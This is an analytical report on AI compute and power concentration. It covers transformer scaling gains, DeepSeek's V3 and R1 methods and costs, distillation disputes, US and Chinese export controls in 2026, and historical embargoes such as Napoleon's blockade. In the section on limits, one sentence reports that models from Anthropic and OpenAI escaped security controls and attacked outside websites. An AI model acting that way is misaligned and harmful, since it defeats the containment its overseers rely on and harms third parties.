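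The fitted curves show how the gap grows. Let *E* be the prediction error above the floor that no model can get below, and *C* the training compute. Then

transformer: *E* = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: *E* = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

To match the transformer's error, the LSTM needs compute that rises as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.39, where *C* is its training compute, so each tenfold increase in *C* makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large. When the researchers removed the components added since 2017, the transformer's exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089, so those components help small and large runs about equally.

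They found one other change whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and others advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute as budgets rise.

Extrapolated to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the move from LSTMs to transformers is worth 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Together they give about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

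ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. A well-funded laboratory and a university group could read the same papers, but the laboratory's efficiency rose thousands-fold and the university group's less than a hundredfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites yearly efficiency gains from this work of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would trail by about nine years at the slower rate and five and a half at the faster one.

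Large developers may also have an advantage in finding such methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps mainly at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. It might even do worse there, and a group that can afford only small tests would reasonably discard it.

### How far to trust the scale result

The direction of this result is better supported than its size. DeepSeek's V3 has over 20,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments, and the 2023 figures extrapolate roughly 100,000-fold beyond the compute used in them. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder version of the same check gives a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each version, but the total of 3,360 is only a rough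 estimate. It is also smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain, by a factor of 6.5.

Developers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might close part of the gap between them. The experiments also left out training data and everything after 2023, including the newer reasoning models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the finding as conclusive, which is too strong given the extrapolation, but its appendix offers an interesting reply on the cause. Algorithms may suit large runs because developers were scaling up at the time. A laboratory whose budget multiplies every year has little reason to look for methods that help only small runs, and a laboratory short of chips can't check whether a method works in large ones. The appendix contrasts two simple models, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms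 and *T* the training compute:

capability = *A* × *T*

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms may help at any scale, or they may stop helping once they need more compute than is available. The historical record is closer to the second possibility, but we can't tell from it whether this is because of how neural networks work or where researchers chose to look. If it is because of where they looked, a long chip shortage would push researchers towards methods that make better use of small training runs, which some academic groups already pursue.

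Some evidence supports this reply. The same paper reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, on a target that is modest by current standards. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest test score fell nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included, which is also hard to reconcile with slow progress at small scale. These figures cover later years and different measures, and small developers probably got part of their gain from better data and from copying larger models. The bias towards large runs is therefore probably real for design changes up to 2023, and weaker for what small developers have done since.

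### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek, which is owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process each *token* (a word or piece of a word). It therefore needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token that a conventional model of the same size would need.

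A mixture-of-experts model wastes chips if a few of its sub-networks, the "experts", receive most of the tokens. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number that affects only how often the model selects it. After each training step, the system lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

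DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones. Low precision causes rounding errors, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and regularly moved partial sums into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Passing data between servers took about as long as computing, so DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe to do both at the same time.

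Small developers can use some of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency techniques more easily than others. DualPipe reduces the time chips sit idle even when there is little communication, but it was mainly designed to hide communication delays in runs that span many servers. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At 8 bits each, V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s. DeepSeek acknowledged that its recommended set-up for running the model is large and could burden small teams.

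Other changes make the model cheaper to run for anyone who can host it. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, and V3 compresses these. V3 can also draft two tokens at a time. The second token is usable 85–90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

### Cheaper to train, more expensive to run

R1 shifted costs in the other direction. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reasoning models had depended heavily on worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek first tried doing without them. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, it had the model produce 16 answers to each mathematics, programming or logic question, and checked them automatically. It then compared the reward *rᵢ* for each answer with the average for its group:

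*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Training makes answers with a positive *Aᵢ* more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A common alternative uses a second network, typically as large as the model, to judge how good an answer should be, but the group average makes that network unnecessary. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand example conversations and further rounds of training, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

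As the model learned to reason, its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the operator pays for every token. DeepSeek also trained an older model, V2.5, on reasoning examples from an R1-series model. V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, but its average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models is worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though with much higher inference costs.

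R1 therefore made it easier to build a strong model on a modest training budget but harder to serve one to many people. That favours owners of large data centres in the access layer, even though DeepSeek published the method and the weights. The smaller, distilled models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 partly offset this advantage because they run on less hardware.

### What the $5.576 million covers

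DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. Pre-training accounted for 96% of that and ran on 2,048 chips for just under two months. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, since it covers only chip time.

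The figure also covers only V3, not R1. V3's final stage of training, priced at $10,000, used reasoning examples from an R1-series model, and that sum almost certainly doesn't include the cost of developing that model.

Much larger figures for DeepSeek's spending measure something else.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's final training, as DeepSeek reported it |
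| About $56 million | All the research computing behind V3, if the final run used a tenth of it, as at OpenAI in 2024 (an illustration, not an estimate) |
| $1.63 billion | Servers bought by High-Flyer and DeepSeek, as estimated by the consultancy SemiAnalysis and cited by CSIS |

The $1.63 billion figure rests on anonymous sources and covers servers that can train many models, answer users' questions and perhaps help High-Flyer trade, so it isn't the cost of V3. The smallest figure is closest to what a competent imitator would pay for computing if its first full run succeeded, while the largest is closer to the cost of being able to invent the methods.

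DeepSeek was well equipped from the start. By mid-2022 High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had over 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced available. CSIS notes that only four other companies in China had that many, all of them large technology firms. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a well-equipped follower can get close to the frontier cheaply, but weak evidence that a poorly equipped one can.

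CSIS also argues that V3 and R1 were on trend. They were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, and costs had been falling fast enough for someone to match those models cheaply by the turn of the year. The surprise for CSIS was that a Chinese laboratory had done it. Measured by years saved, DeepSeek's cost reduction was therefore less of a breakthrough than the reaction to it implied. It was more unusual for DeepSeek to publish its methods in such detail, at a time when leading American developers disclosed little.

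### After 27 January 2025

A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January 2025, and CSIS puts the one-day loss at more than $600 billion. Investors apparently reasoned that if a near-frontier model cost under $6 million to train, the world would need far fewer chips. The shares recovered most of the loss within months.

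Researchers at American universities almost immediately reproduced some of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 results, which also disproved a theory that the Chinese government had fabricated them. Other cheap models followed, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a year later. DeepSeek's published methods plausibly contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of distillation and Moonshot's own research.

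Demand for chips grew in 2025, when OpenAI's data-centre power and the world's stock of AI compute both roughly tripled. The forecast that January that demand would fall was wrong for at least the following year, though this doesn't settle what Nvidia's shares should have been worth at the time.

### Whether efficiency reduces the need for compute

Efficiency always reduces the compute needed for one fixed task. Its effect on the total depends on how much more people use AI once it gets cheaper. Suppose a method cuts the compute per unit of useful work by a factor *B*, and use grows by a factor of *B*^*e*, where *e* is the elasticity of demand. Total compute then changes by a factor of

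*B*^(*e* − 1)

With a tenfold saving and *e* = 0.5, use roughly triples and total compute falls by about two-thirds. With *e* = 1.5, use grows 32-fold and total compute triples. An elasticity above 1 produces the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

For training, the best-known argument that *e* exceeds 1 comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. CSIS quotes him as saying that a more intelligent system is so valuable that companies put all the savings from efficiency gains into training smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources". Amodei is not a neutral source, because his company has to raise money for computing. But the leading developers have behaved as he describes, and a method that saves proportionally more in larger runs, as the transformer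 did, strengthens the incentive to keep training larger models. His argument holds only if extra compute keeps producing abilities that customers or investors will pay for.

The evidence for inference is more mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Better models had opened up a use that barely existed before. Within a single task, however, demand can run out quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas paying for more human work kept producing gains. The elasticity is probably above 1 when lower costs make new uses possible, and below 1 when they only make an existing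 task cheaper.

The growth of 2025 doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending. Competition between laboratories, new products and eager investors would have raised spending anyway, and nobody can observe how the year would have gone without DeepSeek. But the record is strong evidence against the claim that cheap training makes large amounts of compute unnecessary, since total compute tripled while the cost per result fell quickly.

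Who owns AI compute depends on who buys the additional chips. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while DeepSeek released V3 and R1 and made its methods and weights available to anyone.

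## Open release, copying and state limits on models

An organisation can get a capability without training a model. When DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, anyone with enough chips could run them, including people who could never have paid for the research behind them. A capability can also spread through a paid online service, a new model trained on an existing model's answers, employees who change jobs, or theft. Governments can close some of these routes far more easily than others, and in 2026 both the United States and China moved to do so.

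### What each route passes on

| Route | What the recipient ends up with | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A working copy of the model, usually without the training data or code | No, but the developer can withhold its next model |
| Paid access | The model's answers | Yes, the developer or its government can end access at once |
| Distillation | A different model with part of the original's ability | No, but the original's developer can block further copying |
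| Staff moves | The methods those people know | Hardly, though contracts and law can slow them |
| Theft of weights | The same file the developer has, with no legal right to it | No |

An open-weight release gives recipients much less of the methods layer than of the weights layer. ChinaTalk (2026) points out that Chinese developers who publish weights keep their training data, data preparation and training code private. Recipients can adapt the model to their own tasks within the terms of its licence. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while other developers attach more conditions.

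Paying customers usually reach a model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their software send requests to the model on the provider's servers. They can build a business on the model's answers without owning any part of the model.

People carry methods with them when they change employers. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, previously worked for OpenAI. Buying a company transfers its staff, methods and software together, but a government can block an acquisition more easily than it can stop an engineer from resigning. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and made AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. The reversal could not undo anything the two companies' engineers had already learned from each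 other.

A thief gets the model's weights but none of the developer's later improvements. The thief also needs chips to run the model, and a large cloud company that recognised the model could stop it from running. Theft is therefore most useful to those who already own chips, such as states.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way, without using the original's weights. How much the new model learns depends on the questions, so it may come close to the original in programming but stay far behind in other areas. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. The dispute is about competitors who distil a model without its developer's permission.

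In September 2026 Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against individuals associated with Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since a better architecture helps a model learn more from its training examples, including distilled ones.

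The alleged copying was too small to replace pre-training, but large enough to matter a great deal in the later stages of training, where models learn to reason and use tools. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long (an assumption), 200 million exchanges would produce 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 70 times as many. But it needed only about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into its smaller models. Anthropic's count doesn't show how many of the exchanges any developer trained on.

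The effects of the American companies' tighter defences are better evidence of how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, and a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, cites a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A developer that gained little from distillation would hardly have been delayed by losing it, or have looked for a replacement. However, these reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and Chinese developers were also losing access to rented American chips at the time.

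Moonshot's reported switch also shows that a developer blocked by one company can turn to the next best model, so blocking works well only if every provider near the frontier does it. A company can protect a model more reliably by not offering it to the public, but then it gives up most of its customers.

### What a downloaded model costs to run

The number of chips that a downloaded model needs depends first on its size. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among four Chinese models with at least two trillion weights. A model with exactly two trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 25 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is four servers, or 32 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, running all 32 for a year would cost about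 $560,000. Storing the weights at 4 bits would halve the memory they need, usually with some loss of quality, and newer chips hold more.

Beyond that minimum, the number depends on how much text the model has to produce. Suppose it uses 5% of its weights, or 100 billion, for each token, close to the proportion in DeepSeek-V3. Each of those weights takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If it reaches a tenth of its peak, it produces

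(0.1 × 2 × 10¹⁵) / (2 × 10¹¹) = 1,000 tokens a second

At that rate, the 32 chips could generate over five million 500-token answers a day. That is far more than a hospital or a ministry is likely to need, but too few to give 100 million people one answer each per day.

| Daily use per person | Tokens per person | H100s needed for 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten short answers | 5,000 | about 5,800 |
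| Ten answers with long reasoning | 100,000 | about 116,000 |
| An agent working through long tasks | 1 million | about 1.16 million |

These numbers leave out the text the model has to read and assume demand is spread evenly over the day, so real requirements would be higher. The compute in the last row is already about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and slightly more than all of China owned. Even if everyone had the same weights, only a few companies could offer the third kind of service to a large population.

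The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that someone with few chips gains less from a published or stolen model if its results depend on computing for longer on each task. Developers used to improve their models mainly by spending more on training, which they paid for once, and each further copy was fairly cheap to run. If the improvement comes from longer computation instead, the cost returns with every use, so someone with few chips can use the model's full ability only occasionally.

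Ord separates inference at deployment from inference that developers use during training. A developer can pay for long computations, then train the model to reach the same results more directly. The ability is then in the weights, so a copy is worth as much as before. Both kinds of inference seem to contribute together. After training on reasoning examples, DeepSeek's V2.5 scored higher in mathematics but gave longer answers, so its operator still pays for part of the improvement each time the model answers.

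The computing power needed to run a given model is also falling. At Tadepalli's central estimate of a 2.5-fold efficiency gain each year, the 1.16 million chips in the last row would fall to about 74,000 in three years, even without better hardware. By then the newest models will probably need far more, so the inference limit mainly delays wide use of a given model. It also does little to prevent misuse by a small group, such as a gang of hackers, which can rent 32 chips and doesn't have to serve 100 million people.

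### The American order of June 2026

Paid access is the easiest route for a government to close, because it can order the provider to close it. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an unpublished letter from the US Commerce Department required the company to get export licences before offering either model to any foreign person. National Law Review reports that the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about military-intelligence users, which the government had not originally written for chatbots. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Foreign access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions when National Law Review wrote about it later that month.

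President Macron of France raised the danger over lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at that month's G7 summit. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them.

Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days through further letters and added safeguards, so it is a poor example of National Law Review's conclusion that American restrictions arrive instantly and take a lawsuit to lift. The order's more lasting effect was to move some control over access from the companies to the state, and not all of that control returned to them on 1 July. The government allowed some foreign users back before others, and OpenAI reportedly accepted the government's right to approve certain customers.

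### American limits on Chinese models

US officials also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in 2026. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists potential US sanctions among the uncertainties facing China's AI industry.

An existing American rule would do little to restrict Kimi or GLM. In January 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of advanced closed models, including weights trained abroad in data centres that relied on American-designed AI chips. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but had not removed it from the regulations by July 2026, so it could still enforce it without issuing a new one. But the rule covers only closed weights, and only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at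 about 2 × 10²⁵. Restricting Kimi or GLM would require a new measure, probably one aimed at the people and companies that use or host them.

A US ban on hosting Chinese models could have a large effect inside the United States. Z.ai offers models through Amazon's cloud, and most customers there would lose access because few own chips that can run them. This would increase concentration in the United States, since businesses would have fewer alternatives to closed American models. Little would change in other countries, where businesses could keep using the Chinese models, because the ban could not remove copies from private servers in places like Europe or India.

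### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six proposed prohibitions and 17 restrictions among them in Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of the draft. An exporter of a restricted technology needs a licence. For large models, the draft restricts the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

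- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

The operations test currently covers no models, because the largest Chinese training runs use about a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations it requires. If those runs grew fivefold a year, the rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds for the largest models generally, they would reach the threshold in about a year.

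The size test covers Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models. It will cover more if Alibaba carries out its plan for models with five to ten trillion weights. But developers choose how large to make their models, and could stay just below the threshold. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, which it built on a model with 750 billion weights, matches models with two to three trillion, and if that is even roughly true, size is a poor guide to ability.

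The top-ten ranking is the broadest test. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body and counts overall performance, specialised skills, use, safety and training efficiency. A model that does well on one narrow list might therefore need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a model could leave the top ten as newer ones appear. A model with over two trillion weights would still need a licence as it aged, unless the ministries used their stated power to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

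A model may also need a licence, whatever its size, if it was trained on what China calls "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times describes the data and size tests as a combined condition, but both law firms treat them as separate, which would cover many more models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list exceptions, including one for models in which such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total and that meet certain safety conditions.

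### What remains exempt

The Commerce Ministry explained the intended exemptions in a Q&A that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry's main criterion is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | No licence needed |
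| Weights that are already public | No licence needed |
| Small version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| The Chinese provider's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Licence needed |

On paper, the proposal still allows open release, and it treats a company that publishes its weights more leniently than one that keeps them secret but installs the model at a foreign customer's site. The ministry says that exports with an automatic licence could go ahead practically as soon as the company files. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks it is still unclear what that will mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Even if officials grant the licence automatically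 now, requiring one gives them a way to block a release later, which they have not had in this form before.

The exemption for online services also leaves foreign users more dependent on China. A customer who uses a Chinese model through an API has the kind of access Macron complained about, because the weights stay on the provider's servers and the Chinese government can order the provider to cut the customer off.

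### Whether the rules are final

China had apparently not finalised the export restrictions by early December 2026. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls them a proposal. The law firm may have written the article before that date, which slightly weakens the evidence.

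One part did take effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count licensing a model's weights as one of these cases. The rule on foreign control would also cover deals like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus.

Registration has not stopped open release so far. Within a week, a Chinese state media account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had every reason to publicise a smooth start, and this was not a demanding test because no DeepSeek model reaches two trillion weights.

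Developers began adjusting before any rule was final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities. The timing suggests the draft had some influence, but Alibaba had kept several earlier flagship models closed for its own reasons. The draft may also speed up some releases, because weights that are already public stay exempt. ChinaTalk expects this to give companies an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

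### The case for openness

Independence is the argument for open weights that the June order strengthened most. A French company that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a decision in Washington. If it had been running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, neither Washington nor Beijing could have switched the model off remotely. Both governments can still affect that company in other ways. National Law Review warns that using a Chinese model can create legal risk for firms subject to American export rules, and a firm that rents its chips can lose them. Independence therefore requires owning chips as well as weights, which a bank or a ministry can afford but most small businesses can't.

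Open weights also increase competition. Many companies can host the same model, so none of them can charge much more than its costs, and closed providers have to compete with that price. ChinaTalk credits open release with winning Chinese developers trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. The supply of open models therefore depends on whether developers still have business reasons to release them. A company that publishes weights to attract users may stop once it has them, and the public has no claim to its next model.

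Supporters also make a security argument. An alliance that Nvidia announced in July 2026, with partners including Microsoft and IBM, says defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Shivam notes that Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, because wider use of open models sells more chips. The argument could still be right, but attackers can adapt the same models too.

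### The case for limits

Misuse is the best-documented reason for limits. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A developer that sells access to a model can watch for such use and close the account, but nobody can do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computers. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry similarly warns of what malicious groups could do with AI that writes and modifies harmful code.

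Developers can reduce the danger without withholding weights. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned affected organisations of weaknesses before it published GLM-5.3. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive material from the training data is cheap and fairly effective, but imperfect. Closed models can be dangerous too. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had escaped security controls and attacked outside websites. These cases weaken the claim that withholding weights is enough to make a model safe, but a company can at least shut down a closed model after such an incident.

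States also want to protect a lead. Rivals can use and study any published model, and they can distil models offered as paid services. This is a reason to withhold the newest models for some months, but it becomes weaker as those models age and rivals build their own. Withholding models can also backfire, because foreign customers who lose access to American models have good reason to move to Chinese ones, whose developers gain the revenue and experience. The June order lasted less than three weeks for Fable 5, probably too short to move many customers permanently, but it gave every foreign government a concrete reason to want an alternative.

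That alternative exists only while at least one country near the frontier keeps releasing its models. National Law Review names France's Mistral as the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier, but rates its flagship as a strong open-weight model rather than a frontier one. If Washington and Beijing both closed their best models to foreigners, everyone else would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those weights would stop improving. A user six months behind the frontier at the closure would be 18 months behind a year later if the frontier kept advancing, unless someone else trained and released a better model.

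## How a hardware embargo works, and what earlier embargoes did

In a *hardware embargo*, a state refuses to let another state's users buy or rent chips, or the machines and parts used to make them. A government can stop a company from shipping chips, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022. Some older embargoes and blockades, which covered other goods, left the affected country with an industry it had barely had before.

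### From shortage to a second centre

An embargo has little immediate effect on the target. Chips keep working when deliveries stop, so the target can still train and run everything it could the day before. Its position worsens over time as some chips fail, the rest use more electricity than newer ones would, and everyone else keeps buying better chips.

The shortage raises prices, which encourages people to get around the embargo. Smugglers bring in banned goods through third countries, and users rent computers abroad. These routes add cost and risk, so even a leaky embargo works a little like a tariff. Users also find methods that need less of the scarce good, or accept substitutes they used to reject.

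At first, an embargo mostly concentrates capability, because the target country falls behind and the suppliers don't. But the target country's producers, who couldn't compete with imports, now have customers with few alternatives. They earn money and gain experience, and if they improve enough, the world has a second centre of production. Leakage slows this down, since every smuggled chip relieves the shortage but may also take a sale from a domestic producer. A supplier can slow it further by also withholding chipmaking machines.

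### Two blocs, one embargo

As an example with invented numbers, suppose bloc A holds 85 units of compute and triples its stock every year. Bloc B holds 15 units, and an embargo limits its growth to a factor of 1.5 a year.

| Year | A's stock | B's stock | B's share | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 15 | 15% | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 255 | 22.5 | 8% | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 765 | 33.75 | 4% | 2.8 years |

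The lag is the time since A owned as much compute as B owns now, assuming that A was already tripling its stock before year 0:

lag = ln(*A*/*B*) / ln 3

B's stock more than doubles in two years, but its share falls by almost three-quarters. If B had also tripled its stock every year, its share would have stayed at 15% and its lag at 1.6 years.

Even 1.5-fold growth takes some effort. If a fifth of B's chips wear out each year, B loses 3 units in the first year and has to add 10.5. Say smugglers bring in 4.5 and domestic factories make 6. In the second year B has to add 15.75, and if smuggling stays the same, domestic output has to nearly double, to 11.25.

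B could also get more out of each chip. Since its stock grows half as fast as A's, it would have to double its efficiency relative to A every year just to keep its lag in effective compute from growing. Methods that A can copy don't help with this.

A two-year embargo can take much longer than two years to undo. Suppose that after two years B's own chip industry grows enough for B's stock to quadruple every year, while A's still triples. B needs almost five years to get back to a 15% share and almost eleven to match A. No bloc could keep tripling its stock for that long, and B would catch up sooner if A slowed down.

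### French cotton behind Napoleon's blockade

In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, and France had about 900. Britain embargoed its spinning technology until 1843 by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. French spinners obtained blueprints and hired some English and Irish engineers, but lacked the practical experience of British mills. Early in the Napoleonic Wars, French machine-spun yarn in Paris cost at least twice as much as British yarn in London.

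The protection began in 1806, when Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods, hoping to weaken Britain's economy. His forces controlled the French coast fairly well, but smugglers still reached France overland. They used Heligoland and Gothenburg in the north, and Gibraltar and Malta in the south. Northern France had traded with Britain across the Channel, so its supply route became much longer, while the route to southern France changed less.

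Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference as a natural experiment. She reconstructed the trade routes from the shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List* and counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land, because sea transport was cheaper. By this measure, the average distance from London to a French department (an administrative district) rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then compared how much spinning capacity each department added between 1803 and 1812.

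Capacity in the French Empire rose 3.7-fold, from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and it rose most where British yarn had become hardest to get. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance is predicted to have more capacity than one at the 25th, by an amount about equal to the 1812 average. Juhász found no such effect in wool or leather, which Britain traded less and where the technology hadn't changed. Government favour doesn't explain the growth. Napoleon disliked cotton because France had to import it, and in 1810 he offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

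The industry outlasted the blockade. Juhász estimates that each extra spindle a department gained through protection by 1812 led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, but by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports. The long-run estimates are less secure than the short-run ones, because the change in distance is a statistically weak predictor of capacity in 1812. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the wars, so its exports are better evidence that the industry was competitive than the survival of its mills. In the published version (2018), Juhász finds that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

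The comparison with AI chips fails mainly because chip factories cost far more. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, most French machines probably ran by hand, and new firms accounted for most of the early growth. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and needs ASML's lithography machines.

Juhász has also warned against using her study to argue for protection today. According to the American Economic Association, she says multinational firms now move technology and people between countries much more easily. But an embargo that covers machines and expertise blocks those transfers, so her objection is weaker for chips than for ordinary trade.

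### British mills without American cotton

When the American Civil War disrupted Britain's cotton imports, there were no British growers to benefit from reduced foreign competition, because Britain can't grow cotton. British mills bought 77% of their cotton from the United States in 1860 and 17% from India. The Union Navy blockaded the southern ports from April 1861. Although Britain wasn't the target, its textile output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked reduced hours.

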